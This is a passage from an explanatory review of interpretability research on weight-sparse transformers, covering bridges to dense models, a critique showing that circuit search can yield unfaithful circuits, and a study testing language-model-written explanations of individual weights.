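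Mixture-of-experts designs may make sparse models more practical. Gao and colleagues suggest that, because such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, it could have more nonzero weights before features begin to overlap. However, routing tokens to experts does not by itself give each neuron a single meaning. *Sparse Transformer* describes the active parts of these models as still polysemantic, which is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' finding that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary layers. Anyone aiming for one meaning per expert would also need to check whether some of the experts' computation had moved into attention, as it did in Smithline and Mascioli's small models.

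### Bridges to dense models

Because dense models will still need far less compute than sparse ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model along with bridges, small networks that translate between the two models' internal values before every attention and feedforward layer. During training, they also ran hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalized differences between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

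A researcher can then change one understandable value in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. In one test, the researchers gave the models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's value for the type of mark to "single". Translating this change into the dense model sharply raised its probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

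These are two hand-picked examples in a four-layer model, and the method still requires training a sparse model, which takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues propose limiting the compute by training on a narrow set of texts that matter for safety, such as examples of deception.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model performs it. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments with models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks. On a third task, only some of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

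Drori then replaced the task of choosing "he" or "she" to match a name with a nonsense version, in which the circuit had to answer "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 parts for the real task. Training gave the model no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

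Circuits for real tasks could be misleading too. For example, the prompt "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged" should continue with "her". A circuit can get this right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Drori searched for circuits with prompts that always had one male and one female name, where both rules work. The full model was also right on 81% of prompts with two names of the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. Many of the circuits almost always failed on those prompts, which suggests that they used the second rule.

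Normalization contributes to the problem because removing most of a model's parts makes the values in the residual stream smaller, and the final normalization layer then enlarges what is left, so a few weak contributions can decide the answer. When Drori fixed the normalization at its original scale, the circuits became much larger. LayerNorm can restore weak features in SoLU models for the same reason.

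These failures may be less severe in OpenAI's own circuits. Drori set removed parts to zero, which gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori now thinks averages may be more faithful. But Gao and colleagues report that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant values with others that occur in normal use. Drori's criticism is about the search for circuits, so it doesn't settle whether sparse training itself makes models more interpretable.

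### Explaining single weights

One way to avoid the problem is to examine weights without choosing a task or searching for a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set nonzero weights to zero one at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program to identify such places, for example by checking whether the current word is *import* or *from*.

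To test a program, they restored the weight only at the places it identified. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by $\Delta$, and removing it everywhere except at those places raises it by $\Delta_f$, the program accounts for a share

$$1-\frac{\Delta_f}{\Delta}$$

of the weight's effect. If $\Delta$ is 0.0004 and $\Delta_f$ is 0.00004, for example, the share is 90%. A weight passed if this share was at least 75% and if restoring the weight at all the other places recovered at most 25%. The program also had to identify no more than half of all places, since a program that always answered "yes" would account for everything. The percentages below are for nonzero weights:

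| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably across ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they have the same architecture. The sparse one had about six times as many reliably explained weights. The exact rates depend on which language model writes the programs and differed by up to 30 percentage points between the four tested, but all four gave the same ranking of the compared models.

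Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. Some may have a clear role that the programs could not express, because the programs mostly used only a word and its immediate neighbours. Even a successful program identifies only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of the parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they count the weights at zero, which make up about 98% to 99% of the total. Those weights need no explanation because they don't affect the model's output.
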